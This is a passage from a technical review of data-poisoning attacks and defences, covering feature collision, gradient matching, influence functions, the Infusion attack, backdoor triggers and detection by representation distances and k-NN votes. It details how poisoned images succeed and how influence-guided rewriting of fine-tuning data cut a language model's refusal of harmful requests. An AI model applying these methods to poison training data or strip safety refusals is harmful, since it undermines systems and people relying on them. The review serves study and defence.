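In the finished network, the poisoned dogs lay among the birds in the earlier layers, and they and the target moved to the dogs only in the last convolutional layer. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons share features with the target at every level, from edges and patches of colour to more abstract patterns. So the poisons can resemble the target throughout most of the network without colliding with it at the end.

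An attack that doesn't rely on collisions can also push a target out of its own class without choosing which class it ends up in, which collisions can't do. Huang and colleagues did this to a target bird by altering photographs of birds. With 10% of the training set altered, the attack worked in 100% of trials for birds and 95% for airplanes. By the influence formula, the same thing is possible on frozen features, where moving another fish away from the target can lower the target's score.

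Whether the attack succeeds still depends on chance. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks with different random seeds on the same dataset, in which 0.5% of the images were poisoned. Only some of the networks misclassified the target bird. With 5% poisoned, nearly all of them did. The attack had no visible effect on their overall accuracy.

### Why matching gradients is enough

Simulating training takes a lot of computation, so *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) replaced it with a simpler objective, which also explains why collisions tend to fail in end-to-end training.

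Let L(p) be the loss on a poisoned dog p with its correct label. Let L_adv(t) be the loss that the target bird t would have if its label were "dog". One training step of size η on the poison changes the weights by −η∇L(p), so to first order the second loss changes by

−η ∇L_adv(t) · ∇L(p)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that teaches the network to call the poison a dog also teaches it to call the bird a dog. An attacker who could add the bird to the training set with the wrong label would get this effect directly. Geiping and colleagues instead alter correctly labelled dogs until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled bird's. Their objective uses the same two gradients as the influence formula but leaves out the inverse Hessian between them.

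These gradients have an entry for every weight in the network, so their dot product is a sum over the layers. For a fully connected layer the contribution is

(aₚ · aₜ)(eₚ · eₜ)

where a is the vector the layer receives and e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. In the head, a is the representation, and e is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label.

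If the poison and the target collide perfectly, they have the same representation and the same predicted probabilities, and the poison's label is the one the attacker wants for the target. Their gradients for the head's weights are then identical, so a collision is a perfect gradient match if the victim trains only the head. In the earlier layers, the poison's activations still differ from the target's. Their gradients there can point in quite different directions, so the network can reduce the poison's loss through changes that barely affect the target. This fits what happened to the single poisoned frog, and it may also explain why successful poisons from Huang and colleagues resemble the target in the early layers.

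Gradient matching doesn't require a collision even in the head, because only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the target's gradient. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0) and two poisons have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each is 45 degrees away from the target's gradient, but their sum, (2, 0), points in the same direction as the target's. With hundreds of poisons, each one can be far from the target and contribute a small part of the sum. The sum's length doesn't have to match either, because the objective uses cosine similarity.

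The first-order estimate only holds for small steps. If the gradient of L_adv changes by at most M per unit of movement in the weights, and the whole training gradient g makes an angle with cosine c with the target's gradient gₜ, then a training step is certain to lower L_adv as long as

η < 2c‖gₜ‖ / (M‖g‖)

Geiping and colleagues print a similar condition with the ratio of the two lengths inverted, which would permit longer steps when the training gradient is larger. Keeping c positive is hard because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of weights, and the victim's model passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine while training a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. It stayed positive with poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase with clean data, meaning that ordinary training pushed the target away from the wrong class.

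Geiping and colleagues also swapped the objective but kept the rest of the attack the same, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 and training every victim from scratch. On a six-layer network, with pixel changes of up to 32 grey levels, the collision objective succeeded in 52.5% of trials, the Bullseye Polytope objective in 78.75% and gradient matching in 86.25%. On a ResNet-18, with changes of up to 16 levels, the rates were 1.25%, 3.75% and 90%. They attribute the drop in the first two to the deeper network, but they also halved the limit on pixel changes, so depth may not be the whole reason.

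They then measured how far the poisons in a victim network lay from the target and from the centroid of their own class. The poisons were distributed like clean images, with no sign of a collision. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by up to 8 levels let the attack succeed 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. An 8-level change is 16 times Koh and Liang's limit, so these results don't show that changes too small to survive in an image file could poison a network trained this way.

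### Success rates under common conditions

The papers behind these attacks used different networks, datasets and limits on pixel changes, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced several attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for most experiments.

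In the reproduction, the feature-collision attack with end-to-end fine-tuning initially succeeded 92% of the time. Shafahi and colleagues reported 60%, but the reproduction fine-tuned for twice as many passes. The success rate fell to 51% when the networks were trained with standard settings, including random crops and flips of the images. It fell to 7% when each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels, and to 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of an AlexNet. Flipping the target photograph left to right also reduced it to 7%, so the attack was much more specific to the photograph than to the object in it.

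The 8-level result matters most for the role of sensitivity because the original attack penalised large pixel changes but set no firm limit on them. Some of the reproduced poisons were unrecognisable, including a cat shown by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The early end-to-end results therefore give little evidence about whether invisible changes can move a representation far enough to poison a network that keeps learning.

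The common benchmark limits every pixel change to 8 levels. In the frozen-feature test, φ is trained on other images, and the victim then trains a new head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains every layer on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Frozen φ, known to attacker | Frozen φ, unknown to attacker | All layers, from scratch |
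|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Surrounding the target (2019) | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 |

An appendix to the same paper gives 16% and 24%, instead of 22% and 33%, for the first two attacks on a known φ. An attacker who knows φ does far better than one who doesn't, and training every layer from scratch defeats nearly all attacks aimed at the penultimate layer. Gradient matching did much better, but its 26% is an average of 45% on the architecture the attacker used and 25% and 8% on two others.

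Attacks on the penultimate layer sometimes work even when the network is trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against a VGG16 network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 32% for gradient matching. They ran only 25 trials of each attack, so the difference could easily be chance, but 44% is clearly more than zero. Together with the result for the six-layer network in the Witches' Brew experiments, this suggests that the architecture affects how easily training can undo a collision.

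The benchmark also gives some evidence that more training data constrains the head. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the 2019 surrounding attack, against victims that retrained only the head, fell from 100% to 26%. A ResNet-18 representation has 512 entries, so a head can fit all 500 images but usually can't fit all 50,000. The leverage argument predicts this drop, although making 500 poisons work together may also be harder than making five. The success rate of the collision attack, where the victim trained every layer, rose from 46% to 78%.

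### How training can create sensitivity

In all these attacks, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the network can lower its loss by undoing any displacement of their representations towards another class. In an ordinary backdoor, the labels are wrong. If dog images containing a small pattern are labelled "airplane", the network can lower its loss by making that pattern move the representation from the dogs to the airplanes.

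Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied this movement in a 110-layer residual network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker added a small L-shaped pattern to 1% of the training images and relabelled them as class 0. Granziol plotted the images along their directions of greatest variation, using first their pixels and then their penultimate-layer representations. In the pixel plot, class-1 images with the pattern were indistinguishable from clean ones. In the penultimate layer, the pattern moved images from class 1 and the eight other non-target classes into one compact region near the mean of class 0.

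Granziol explains this by neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's representations to concentrate around their class means once it fits its training data almost perfectly. An image labelled "airplane" in training moves towards the airplane mean whatever it shows. Neural collapse would also draw a correctly labelled poisoned frog back towards the other frogs, as Shafahi and colleagues observed. It doesn't determine where the target goes, because the target isn't in the training data.

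The match with the theory isn't exact, because the images with the pattern had a visibly smaller spread than the clean classes, and Granziol did not work out how much that matters. Still, the backdoor result shows that a network can learn from poisoned data to shift its representation a long way in response to a small change in the input, whereas Koh and Liang's attack used sensitivity that Inception v3 already had. The result doesn't show how far the representations of correctly labelled poisons move in networks of this kind.

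## How far can influence functions be trusted in deep networks?

Koh and Liang used influence functions to poison a head on frozen features, but the formula also applies to a network trained end to end if θ includes every layer's weights. How well it works there depends on whether its assumptions hold and, when they fail, on how large the errors in the estimates are.

### What the formula assumes

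The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is convex with a single minimum, that training has reached that minimum, and that the change to the training data is small.

The dog-versus-fish classifier needs its penalty on large weights to meet the conditions on the loss and the minimum. Its head has more weights than there are training photographs, so some choice of its weights separates the photographs perfectly, and doubling those weights always lowers the logistic loss. Without the penalty, the loss would therefore have no minimum at which to compute a Hessian.

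End-to-end training breaks these conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that networks with more weights than they need have many optima, and that training usually stops at weights that aren't optimal. The Hessian at those weights may have zero eigenvalues, which make it non-invertible, or negative ones, which mean the loss curves downwards in some directions.

Researchers usually get around this by replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and therefore has no negative eigenvalues. They then add a small constant λ to every eigenvalue, which is called damping. If λ is 0.001, the inverse still multiplies the gradient by about 4 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.25, but by only 909 instead of 10,000 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. Damping therefore distorts the estimate most in weakly constrained directions,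 which are the ones that poisoning exploits.

### Underestimates when weights outnumber examples

Even on frozen features, changing one photograph may be too large a change for the influence-function formula. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested the formula on the dog-versus-fish data. They trained a mildly regularized logistic regression on the Inception representations of the 1,800 photographs, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the model. The influence function typically underestimated how much the deletions changed the model's predictions and losses.

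The cause is the Hessian. Deleting a photograph also removes its contribution to the curvature, which leaves the head freer to move, but the formula keeps the old Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by using the Hessian of the remaining examples. In a logistic regression, the correction for one photograph amounts to dividing the influence estimate by 1 − leverage, where

leverage = (1/n) · u(1−u) · h · H⁻¹h

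Here h is the photograph's representation and u is the model's uncertainty about it. The correction is exact for the mean of ten numbers. The influence function estimated that deleting the 14 would lower the mean by 0.9. Each number has a leverage of 0.1, so the corrected estimate is 0.9/(1 − 0.1) = 1, which is the true change.

On the dog-versus-fish data, the rescaled estimates closely matched the effects of refitting, while the ordinary estimates were accurate only with a strong penalty. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested both kinds of estimate on 40,000 film reviews with 512-entry representations. The two agreed when there were far more reviews than entries, and the ordinary estimates got worse as the number of reviews fell.

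An attacker who uses the clean model to forecast the effect of a poison makes the opposite error and overestimates it. In the earlier example of a photograph that moves 10 units along a weakly constrained direction, the forecast is about 15 times too large. After the head has trained on it, the photograph has a leverage of 0.93, so a defender's estimate of the effect of deleting it is about 15 times too small. The two estimates can therefore differ by a factor of more than 200, even though they use the same formula on the same photograph.

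Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled test image to a training set of trucks and cars, then tried to predict how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The influence function again underestimated the effect. On frozen features, it should also underestimate the effect of a perfect feature collision, which acts on the head like a mislabelled copy of the target.

Their correction handles each example separately and adds up the results. Its proof assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly perpendicular directions, and poisons that work together can break that assumption. Suppose two identical poisons each extend 3 units along a direction in which the squared extents of all the other photographs add up to 1. With a squared-error loss, one poison produces 90% of the change it needs, and two produce about 95%. Deleting either one lowers the change only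 to 90%, so the two separate effects add up to about 10%, but deleting both removes the full 95%.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, estimated how deleting single training examples would affect several networks, then deleted the examples and continued training from the finished weights. They started with a network that classifies iris flowers and is small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

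They then moved to larger networks and images. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual effects for the 40 most influential training images, in networks trained with weight decay. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The "hardest" test image is the one with the highest loss, and the "median" one has a typical loss.

| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median |
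|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Each correlation is based on one test image and 40 training images, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 means little. But the drop from 0.95 for the small network to 0.24 for ResNet-50 is too large to be chance. Weight decay didn't reliably raise the correlation. On the hardest CIFAR-10 image, VGG13 had a correlation of 0.79 without it and 0.67 with it.

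The median columns matter more for targeted poisoning, because the attacker usually picks a target that the network classifies correctly, and such an image rarely has a high loss. But the attacker needs good estimates only for the most influential training images. In the small network, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate for the 100 most influential images and much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile. Part of this gap arises because the less influential images had similar scores, so small errors could change their order.

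Basu and colleagues attribute the fragility of influence functions partly to the curvature of the loss, which increased with depth. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because they thought the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) interpret the same failures differently in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They argue that influence functions in deep networks are good estimates of a quantity other than the effect of retraining.

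"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" splits the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. One part comes from where retraining starts. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a squared-error loss, and that one training example requires a + b = 2 and another requires a − b = 0. Gradient descent from a = 3, b = 0 ends at a = b = 1, which fits both examples. If the second example is deleted, retraining from the original starting point changes a and b by equal amounts until a + b = 2, and ends at a = 2.5, b = −0.5. Continuing from a = b = 1 changes nothing, because those weights already fit the remaining example. The influence function also predicts no change, since the deleted example's loss has zero gradient at a = b = 1. The estimate is therefore exact for continued training, but it misses the change of 1.5 in each weight that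 retraining from the start produces.

Damping also contributes to the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. Adding λ to the eigenvalues of H is equivalent to penalising movement of the weights away from their current values, and real retraining has no such penalty. Stopping training early contributes too, because if the network was still improving, further training without the deleted example changes it mostly through the extra training. The rest of the mismatch is approximation error, from the first-order approximation and from computing H⁻¹ times a vector only roughly.

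Bae and colleagues then define a quantity that removes the first three parts. The proximal Bregman response to giving an example z extra weight ε is the set of weights that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the current set of weights, which doesn't have to be an optimum, and Dᵢ measures how far the network's output for training image i has moved from its current output. The general form of D is called a Bregman divergence. For the usual classification loss it works out as

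Dᵢ = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

where the sum runs over the classes, and pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of class k under the old and new weights. The true labels drop out. The response is therefore the change in the network when something raises or lowers the loss on z while keeping the predictions for the training images, and the weights themselves, close to what they were.

Bae and colleagues tested this on networks trained on MNIST. They deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates with three outcomes. The table gives the correlations for the resulting change in test loss.

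| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The paper describes deleting 20 examples per network, and with 20 points a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 can easily be chance. Most of the correlations with actual retraining are therefore indistinguishable from zero, while those with the proximal Bregman response are clearly high. For LeNet, though, the rank correlation with the response was only 0.52, so the estimates didn't order the examples very well even by that measure. In a logistic regression with a penalty, all five parts of the mismatch between the estimates and retraining were small.

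Bae and colleagues' results disagree in places with those of Basu and colleagues. Basu and colleagues reported that continuing from the trained weights gives nearly the same result as retraining from scratch, but the two give quite different correlations in Bae and colleagues' table. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship with depth, and found that the first-order approximation improves as a network gets wider. This last result is compatible with Basu and colleagues' finding that width lowers the correlation with retraining, because the approximation error is only one of the five parts of the gap between influence estimates and retraining.

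Later work has largely adopted the new definition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a standard alternative to the original form and reports that the original performs poorly in practice.

Bae and colleagues suggest that the proximal Bregman response can replace actual retraining in most applications, including poisoning attacks. This is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples but less convincing for poisoning, where success depends on the predictions of the network the victim actually trains. A high correlation with the response shows that the influence formula approximates its own idealised objective well. How useful that is to an attacker depends on how closely the victim's training resembles that objective. Training from random weights does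 not come close, but briefly fine-tuning the attacker's own snapshot comes fairly close because, as Bae and colleagues point out, taking few steps has a similar effect to penalising movement of the weights.

### Randomness between training runs

Retraining is also a noisy standard for judging the estimates. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, picked two test images at random, and deleted each of the 50 most influential training images in turn, training for two more passes each time. The correlation between estimates and outcomes was below 0.15 for both test images. When they trained the network for two more passes on all of the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The effect of deleting a single image has to be detected against changes of that size, so the low correlations may be due more to noise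 in retraining than to errors in the estimates.

By a rough calculation, averaging this noise away can take hundreds of runs. Suppose an alteration changes the target's loss by e on average, and the loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging m runs with the alteration and m without it leaves a standard error of σ√(2/m). For e to be twice the standard error, m must be 8(σ/e)². If σ is ten times e, that means 800 runs of each kind.

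Poisoning attacks are subject to the same randomness between training runs, which is why only some of the 72 networks that Huang and colleagues trained on one poisoned dataset misclassified the target. An influence estimate that ignores the random seed can at best predict how often an attack will work.

Experimenters can reduce the noise by fixing its sources. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* kept the order of the training data the same in every run, but an arbitrary change to the data could still shift the results. On a test of whether a language model avoids refusing harmless requests, deleting randomly chosen training examples had a larger effect than deleting the examples with the most extreme influence scores. The random deletion raised the score from 0.516 to 0.600, while the two influence-based deletions left it at 0.516 in one case and lowered it to 0.472 in the other.

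### Infusion

Infusion, an attack by Rosser and colleagues, is the clearest test of influence-based poisoning in a network whose layers are all trained. Altering 100 CIFAR-10 training images raised the share of trials in which the network predicted the target class from 10% to 37%.

Their set-up is close to the proximal Bregman response. They used a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, approximated layer by layer. They computed the influences at a snapshot taken after nine passes through the data, then retrained from that snapshot for one pass with the same optimiser state, so the weights had little time to move.

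The size of the changes to the images, which Rosser and colleagues describe as imperceptible, is less clear. The March 2026 version of the paper gives a limit of 1.0 per pixel value, which would allow any change at all on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But the search took 50 steps of 0.001, so if each step moved a value by at most 0.001, as in the standard method, the total change was at most 0.05. The paper doesn't state the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 grey levels. Many programs divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly a quarter of the brightness range, before training, and on that scale 0.05 is about 3 grey levels. The limit in Koh and Liang's attack was half a level, so Infusion's changes could have been up to about 25 times as large on the first scale, or 6 times as large on the second.

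The target class's probability rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average with a standard deviation of 28. Because it never fell, a standard deviation larger than the average means that many of the rises were small and a minority were very large. The 100% figure therefore includes many trials in which the attack had almost no practical effect.

Rosser and colleagues also compared Infusion with cruder poisoning attacks, running 50 trials per method. Replacing the most influential training image with a copy of the target, labelled as the class the attacker wants, was less effective than Infusion's 100 subtle alterations. Replacing all 100 images with mislabelled copies was more effective, although Infusion sometimes matched it. So each altered image had less effect than a mislabelled copy would have had, but the altered images kept their correct labels.

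Rosser and colleagues measured how the effect fades with longer training by moving the starting point back from the ninth pass towards random weights. The altered images generally had less effect the earlier training began. Rosser and colleagues suggest that longer training gives the network more opportunity to recover, and that the effects the first-order formula leaves out accumulate. Starting from random weights also removes the snapshot the attacker used for the calculation. Bae and colleagues' results suggest that this would matter by itself.

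Altered images made for one architecture had a weaker and less consistent effect on another. The effect transferred better from a simple convolutional network to a residual network than in the other direction, and much better for some pairs of classes than for others.

In language models, the attack raised the probability of the attacker's target words more than that of comparable words, but it almost never changed the model's top answer. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive a full training run. The language experiments differed from the image experiments in several ways, including model size, the share of altered data and the need to change whole words, so they don't show which difference weakened the attack.

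### Reweighting and rewriting in language models

Influence functions estimate the effect of giving an example more or less weight, so the most direct test is to reweight examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) ran this test on four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters, aiming to change how often they decline to answer questions with no known answer. The study ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour, took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, and either deleted these examples or doubled their weight.

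The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't produce a consistent pattern either. The paper then kept the questions in the same selected examples but replaced the answers with ones that showed the desired behaviour or its opposite, a change the formula doesn't describe. This worked much better than deleting or reweighting the examples, and better than rewriting randomly chosen ones.

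The same contrast appeared for refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard test, a model with seven billion weights scored 0.841 for refusing. Rewriting the examples that the influence function had ranked as most helpful, so that the model learned to comply, lowered this to 0.416. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631, and deleting the helpful examples lowered it only to 0.825. Choosing examples by influence made little difference on another test of harmful requests, where rewriting random examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346 and rewriting the helpful ones lowered it to 0.334.

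The paper remarks that Infusion's effects fade with longer training, but it is commenting on Rosser and colleagues' results, which it didn't test. In its own experiments, the effects of influence-guided changes often faded, but not always. Rewriting supposedly helpful examples often produced a large early change that then faded, whereas the effect of rewriting supposedly harmful examples could appear slowly and keep growing until late in training. For one of the four models, however, rewriting the harmful examples didn't have the largest final effect.

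One of its experiments compares influence with representations directly, using a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Examples at both ends of the influence ranking lay farther along this direction than the average example, but they weren't the most extreme ones. Rewriting the most extreme examples to encourage answering worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them to encourage declining did much less, probably because many already contained an answer that declined. The location of an example's representation therefore gives some indication of how useful the example is to an intervention, but the answer it already contains also matters.

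### Whether to use the last layer

Computing influence over billions of weights takes too much memory, so researchers often use only some of the layers. The last layer is an obvious choice, and in frozen-feature training it is the only correct one because the other layers don't change. In end-to-end training, omitting the earlier layers leaves out their part of the gradient. The poisons in the Witches' Brew experiments lay among clean images in the penultimate layer, so an estimate based on the last layer could have missed much of what made them work.

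There is little agreement on which layers work best for computing influence in language models. A 2022 paper by Yeh and colleagues favoured the first layer, which turns words into vectors, because they considered layers with less cancellation more informative. Cancellation occurs when training examples push the same weight strongly in opposite directions. The weight hardly moves, but its gradients are still large and can dominate the influence scores.

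Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, argue that cancellation is an unreliable guide to which layers to use. They added noise to the training data for eight language tasks, fine-tuned four models with up to seven billion weights, and computed influence scores separately for the first layer, four groups of attention layers and the final classifier. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained, repeating each configuration with ten random seeds. The middle attention layers gave better scores than the first or last layer. Combining layers by ranking or voting also often worked better than averaging their scores, because it prevents one layer's very large scores from dominating the result.

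This tests how well the scores find bad training examples, and inaccurate scores can still do that if they rank the bad examples near the bottom. Vitel and Chhabra's methods also include simple gradient products with no inverse Hessian. Their results therefore support using the middle layers to clean a dataset, but don't show that influence computed there would predict the effect of an attack. Vitel and Chhabra note that a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which averaged over all the layers, found that influence functions did poorly at detecting harmful data and backdoors. They think a better choice of layers could improve detection.

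### What an attack's success says about sensitivity

For a head trained on frozen features, a successful attack with correct labels shows that the representations moved, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. The representation may not have moved far enough, or it may have moved in a direction in which many other photographs constrain the head. The model may also have been so confident about the altered photograph that the photograph barely affected training.

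In end-to-end training, even a successful attack isn't evidence that the altered images' penultimate-layer representations moved far. An image's representation and label determine only the head's gradient, so an attacker can steer the network through the earlier layers without changing those representations. An influence-based attack needs a training gradient that responds strongly to small changes in the pixels. This response depends partly on the sensitivity of φ.

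Rosser and colleagues' 37% therefore doesn't measure how sensitive their network's representations were. They didn't report how far the altered images moved in class radii, but someone with the code could measure this with little compute. They could pass the 100 altered images and their originals through the snapshot from before the last pass of training, then do the same with the images altered by random noise. If the attack's images moved much farther than the noisy ones, and the trials with the largest displacements also had the largest rises in the target's probability, displacement would be a plausible cause of those rises. If they moved no farther, the attack must have worked through the gradients of the earlier layers. Repeating the measurement after the last pass would also show whether training had already begun to move the altered images back.

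## Can a few poisoned images be found from their representations?

Koh and Liang's altered photographs look normal, but the alterations moved their representations by about one class radius. Koh and Liang suggested that a defender might therefore detect such attacks by examining the representations, but they didn't test this.

The poisoned photographs in the earlier attack can be detected more simply, because every altered pixel value rounds to its original grey level. A defender can compute φ(x) before and after rounding the pixels. Rounding moves a poisoned image's representation back by a class radius but doesn't change the representation of an image read straight from an ordinary file. This test fails if the software resizes the images first, because resizing gives clean images fractional values too. Later attacks change pixels by several grey levels, which survive rounding, so a defender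 has to score the representations themselves to find those poisons.

### Distance from the class centroid

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance between an image's representation h and the centroid c of the images with the same label:

E(x) = ‖h − c‖

Suppose a photograph starts one class radius r from its centroid and moves a distance d. If θ is the angle between the movement and the line from the centroid to the photograph, the new distance is

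√(r² + d² + 2rd cos θ)

If d equals r, a photograph that moves directly away from the centroid ends 2r from it, one that moves directly towards it ends at the centroid, and one that moves at right angles ends √2·r (about 1.41r) away. The last case is typical, because two unrelated directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

Whether a distance of 1.41r stands out depends on how much the distances vary within the class. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of r and a standard deviation of 0.1r, the photograph is 4.1 standard deviations out, and a class of 900 would almost never contain a clean photograph that far away. If the standard deviation is 0.25r, the photograph is 1.7 standard deviations out, and about 44 of the 900 clean photographs would lie farther from the centroid.

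A feature collision places a poisoned image's representation close to the target's, among the representations of another class. Suppose a poisoned dog image collides with a fish. If the dog and fish centroids are a distance D apart and both classes have root-mean-square radius r, the root-mean-square distance from a fish to the dog centroid is √(D² + r²), and the poisoned dog will typically be about that far away too. Compared with r for an ordinary dog, this is 2.2r when D = 2r, which is easy to notice, but only 1.1r when D = 0.5r. Distance to the centroid should therefore catch collisions when φ separates the classes well and miss them when it doesn't.

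### Weighting the directions

Euclidean distance treats every direction alike. The Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation in each direction by how much the class varies there:

M(x)² = (h − c) · Σ⁻¹(h − c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the class's representations. Suppose the class radius is 10 and a photograph moves 3 units along a direction in which the class has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its Euclidean distance rises from 10 to about 10.4, which nobody would notice. In that one direction it now lies 30 standard deviations out.

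The leverage of a training example works similarly. Its formula contains h · H⁻¹h, and Koh and Liang describe the Hessian H as a weighted covariance matrix, in which photographs the model is unsure about count for more. Leverage also measures from the origin instead of the centroid and pools both classes. Both scores are large when a photograph's representation extends far along a low-variance direction. Influence-based poisons tend to move in such directions, so the low variance that makes a direction useful to the attacker also raises the scores.

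In practice the defender has to estimate Σ from data that may include the poison. The 900 dogs vary in at most 899 of the 2,048 directions, so the estimate has no inverse. If the defender uses only the directions in which the dogs do vary, and the representations are linearly independent, all 900 get the same score, poisoned or not. Leverage is also the same for every photograph when a head without a penalty can fit them all. The defender can avoid this by adding a constant to every variance or by estimating Σ from other photographs.

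Poisons are also harder to detect because they increase the variance along the direction they use. Among n photographs, a single one can't lie more than about √n standard deviations from the mean in any direction, which is 30 for a class of 900. If ten poisons share a direction, the limit falls to √(900/10), or about 9.5. A photograph at either limit would still be conspicuous if the defender knew which direction to check, but M combines the deviations in all directions. For normally distributed representations with 192 entries, as in the AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues poisoned, M² averages 192 with a standard deviation of about 20. A photograph that is 3 standard deviations out in one direction adds only about 9 to this. It would have to be nearly 8 out to raise M² by three of M²'s own standard deviations.

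Another option is to measure how much each training example affects its own loss. Koh and Liang used this self-influence to find wrong labels in a set of 4,147 emails, 10% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the spam filter with fewer checks than going by the highest loss or at random. For a logistic regression, self-influence is proportional to u² · (h · H⁻¹h), where u is one minus the probability the model assigns to the example's label. If the head has fitted a poisoned image closely enough to assign its label a probability of 98%, u² is 0.0004, so the score can be tiny for the poisons that worked best. Computing u with a head trained without the image being scored would avoid this problem.

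### A vote among the nearest neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the labels of nearby images instead of distances to a centroid. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the representation of every training image.
2. For each image, find the k images whose representations are nearest in Euclidean distance.
3. Find the most common label among those k images.
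4. Remove the image if its own label is different.

If a poisoned image labeled "dog" has a representation close to that of a fish image, most of its k nearest neighbors are fish, so its label differs from the majority label. Other poisoned images nearby are also labeled "dog", so k has to be large enough for the clean fish images to outnumber them.

A small example shows how k affects the defence. Four clean dogs are at the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and four clean fish are at (6,0), (7,0), (6,1) and (7,1). The attacker wants a fish at (6.5, 0.5), which isn't in the training set, to be classified as a dog, so they place two poisons labelled "dog" at (6.4, 0.5) and (6.6, 0.5). With k = 5, the nearest neighbours of each poison are the other poison and the four fish. The vote is four to one for "fish", so the defence removes the poison. The nearest neighbours of each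 clean fish are the other three fish and the two poisons, so it stays. The table repeats the vote for other values of k.

| k | Poisons removed (of 2) | Clean fish removed (of 4) | Clean dogs removed (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With k = 1, the poisons vouch for each other and outvote the fish. With k = 7, the fish run out of fish neighbours, and distant dogs decide the vote. In general, if m poisons sit among N clean members of the target's class and all the other neighbours come from the poisons' class, the clean members survive the vote when

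2m < k < 2(N − 1)

Here the window is 4 < k < 6, which is narrow only because the classes are tiny. With 50 images per class and 5 poisons, it runs from 10 to 98.

Peri and colleagues found much the same limits in experiments on sets of that size. The defence was close to its best success rate at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and stopped every attack once k was above 50. Accuracy on clean test images fell slightly when k passed 100 and sharply when it passed 200. They recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class, which can be set without knowing the number of poisons.

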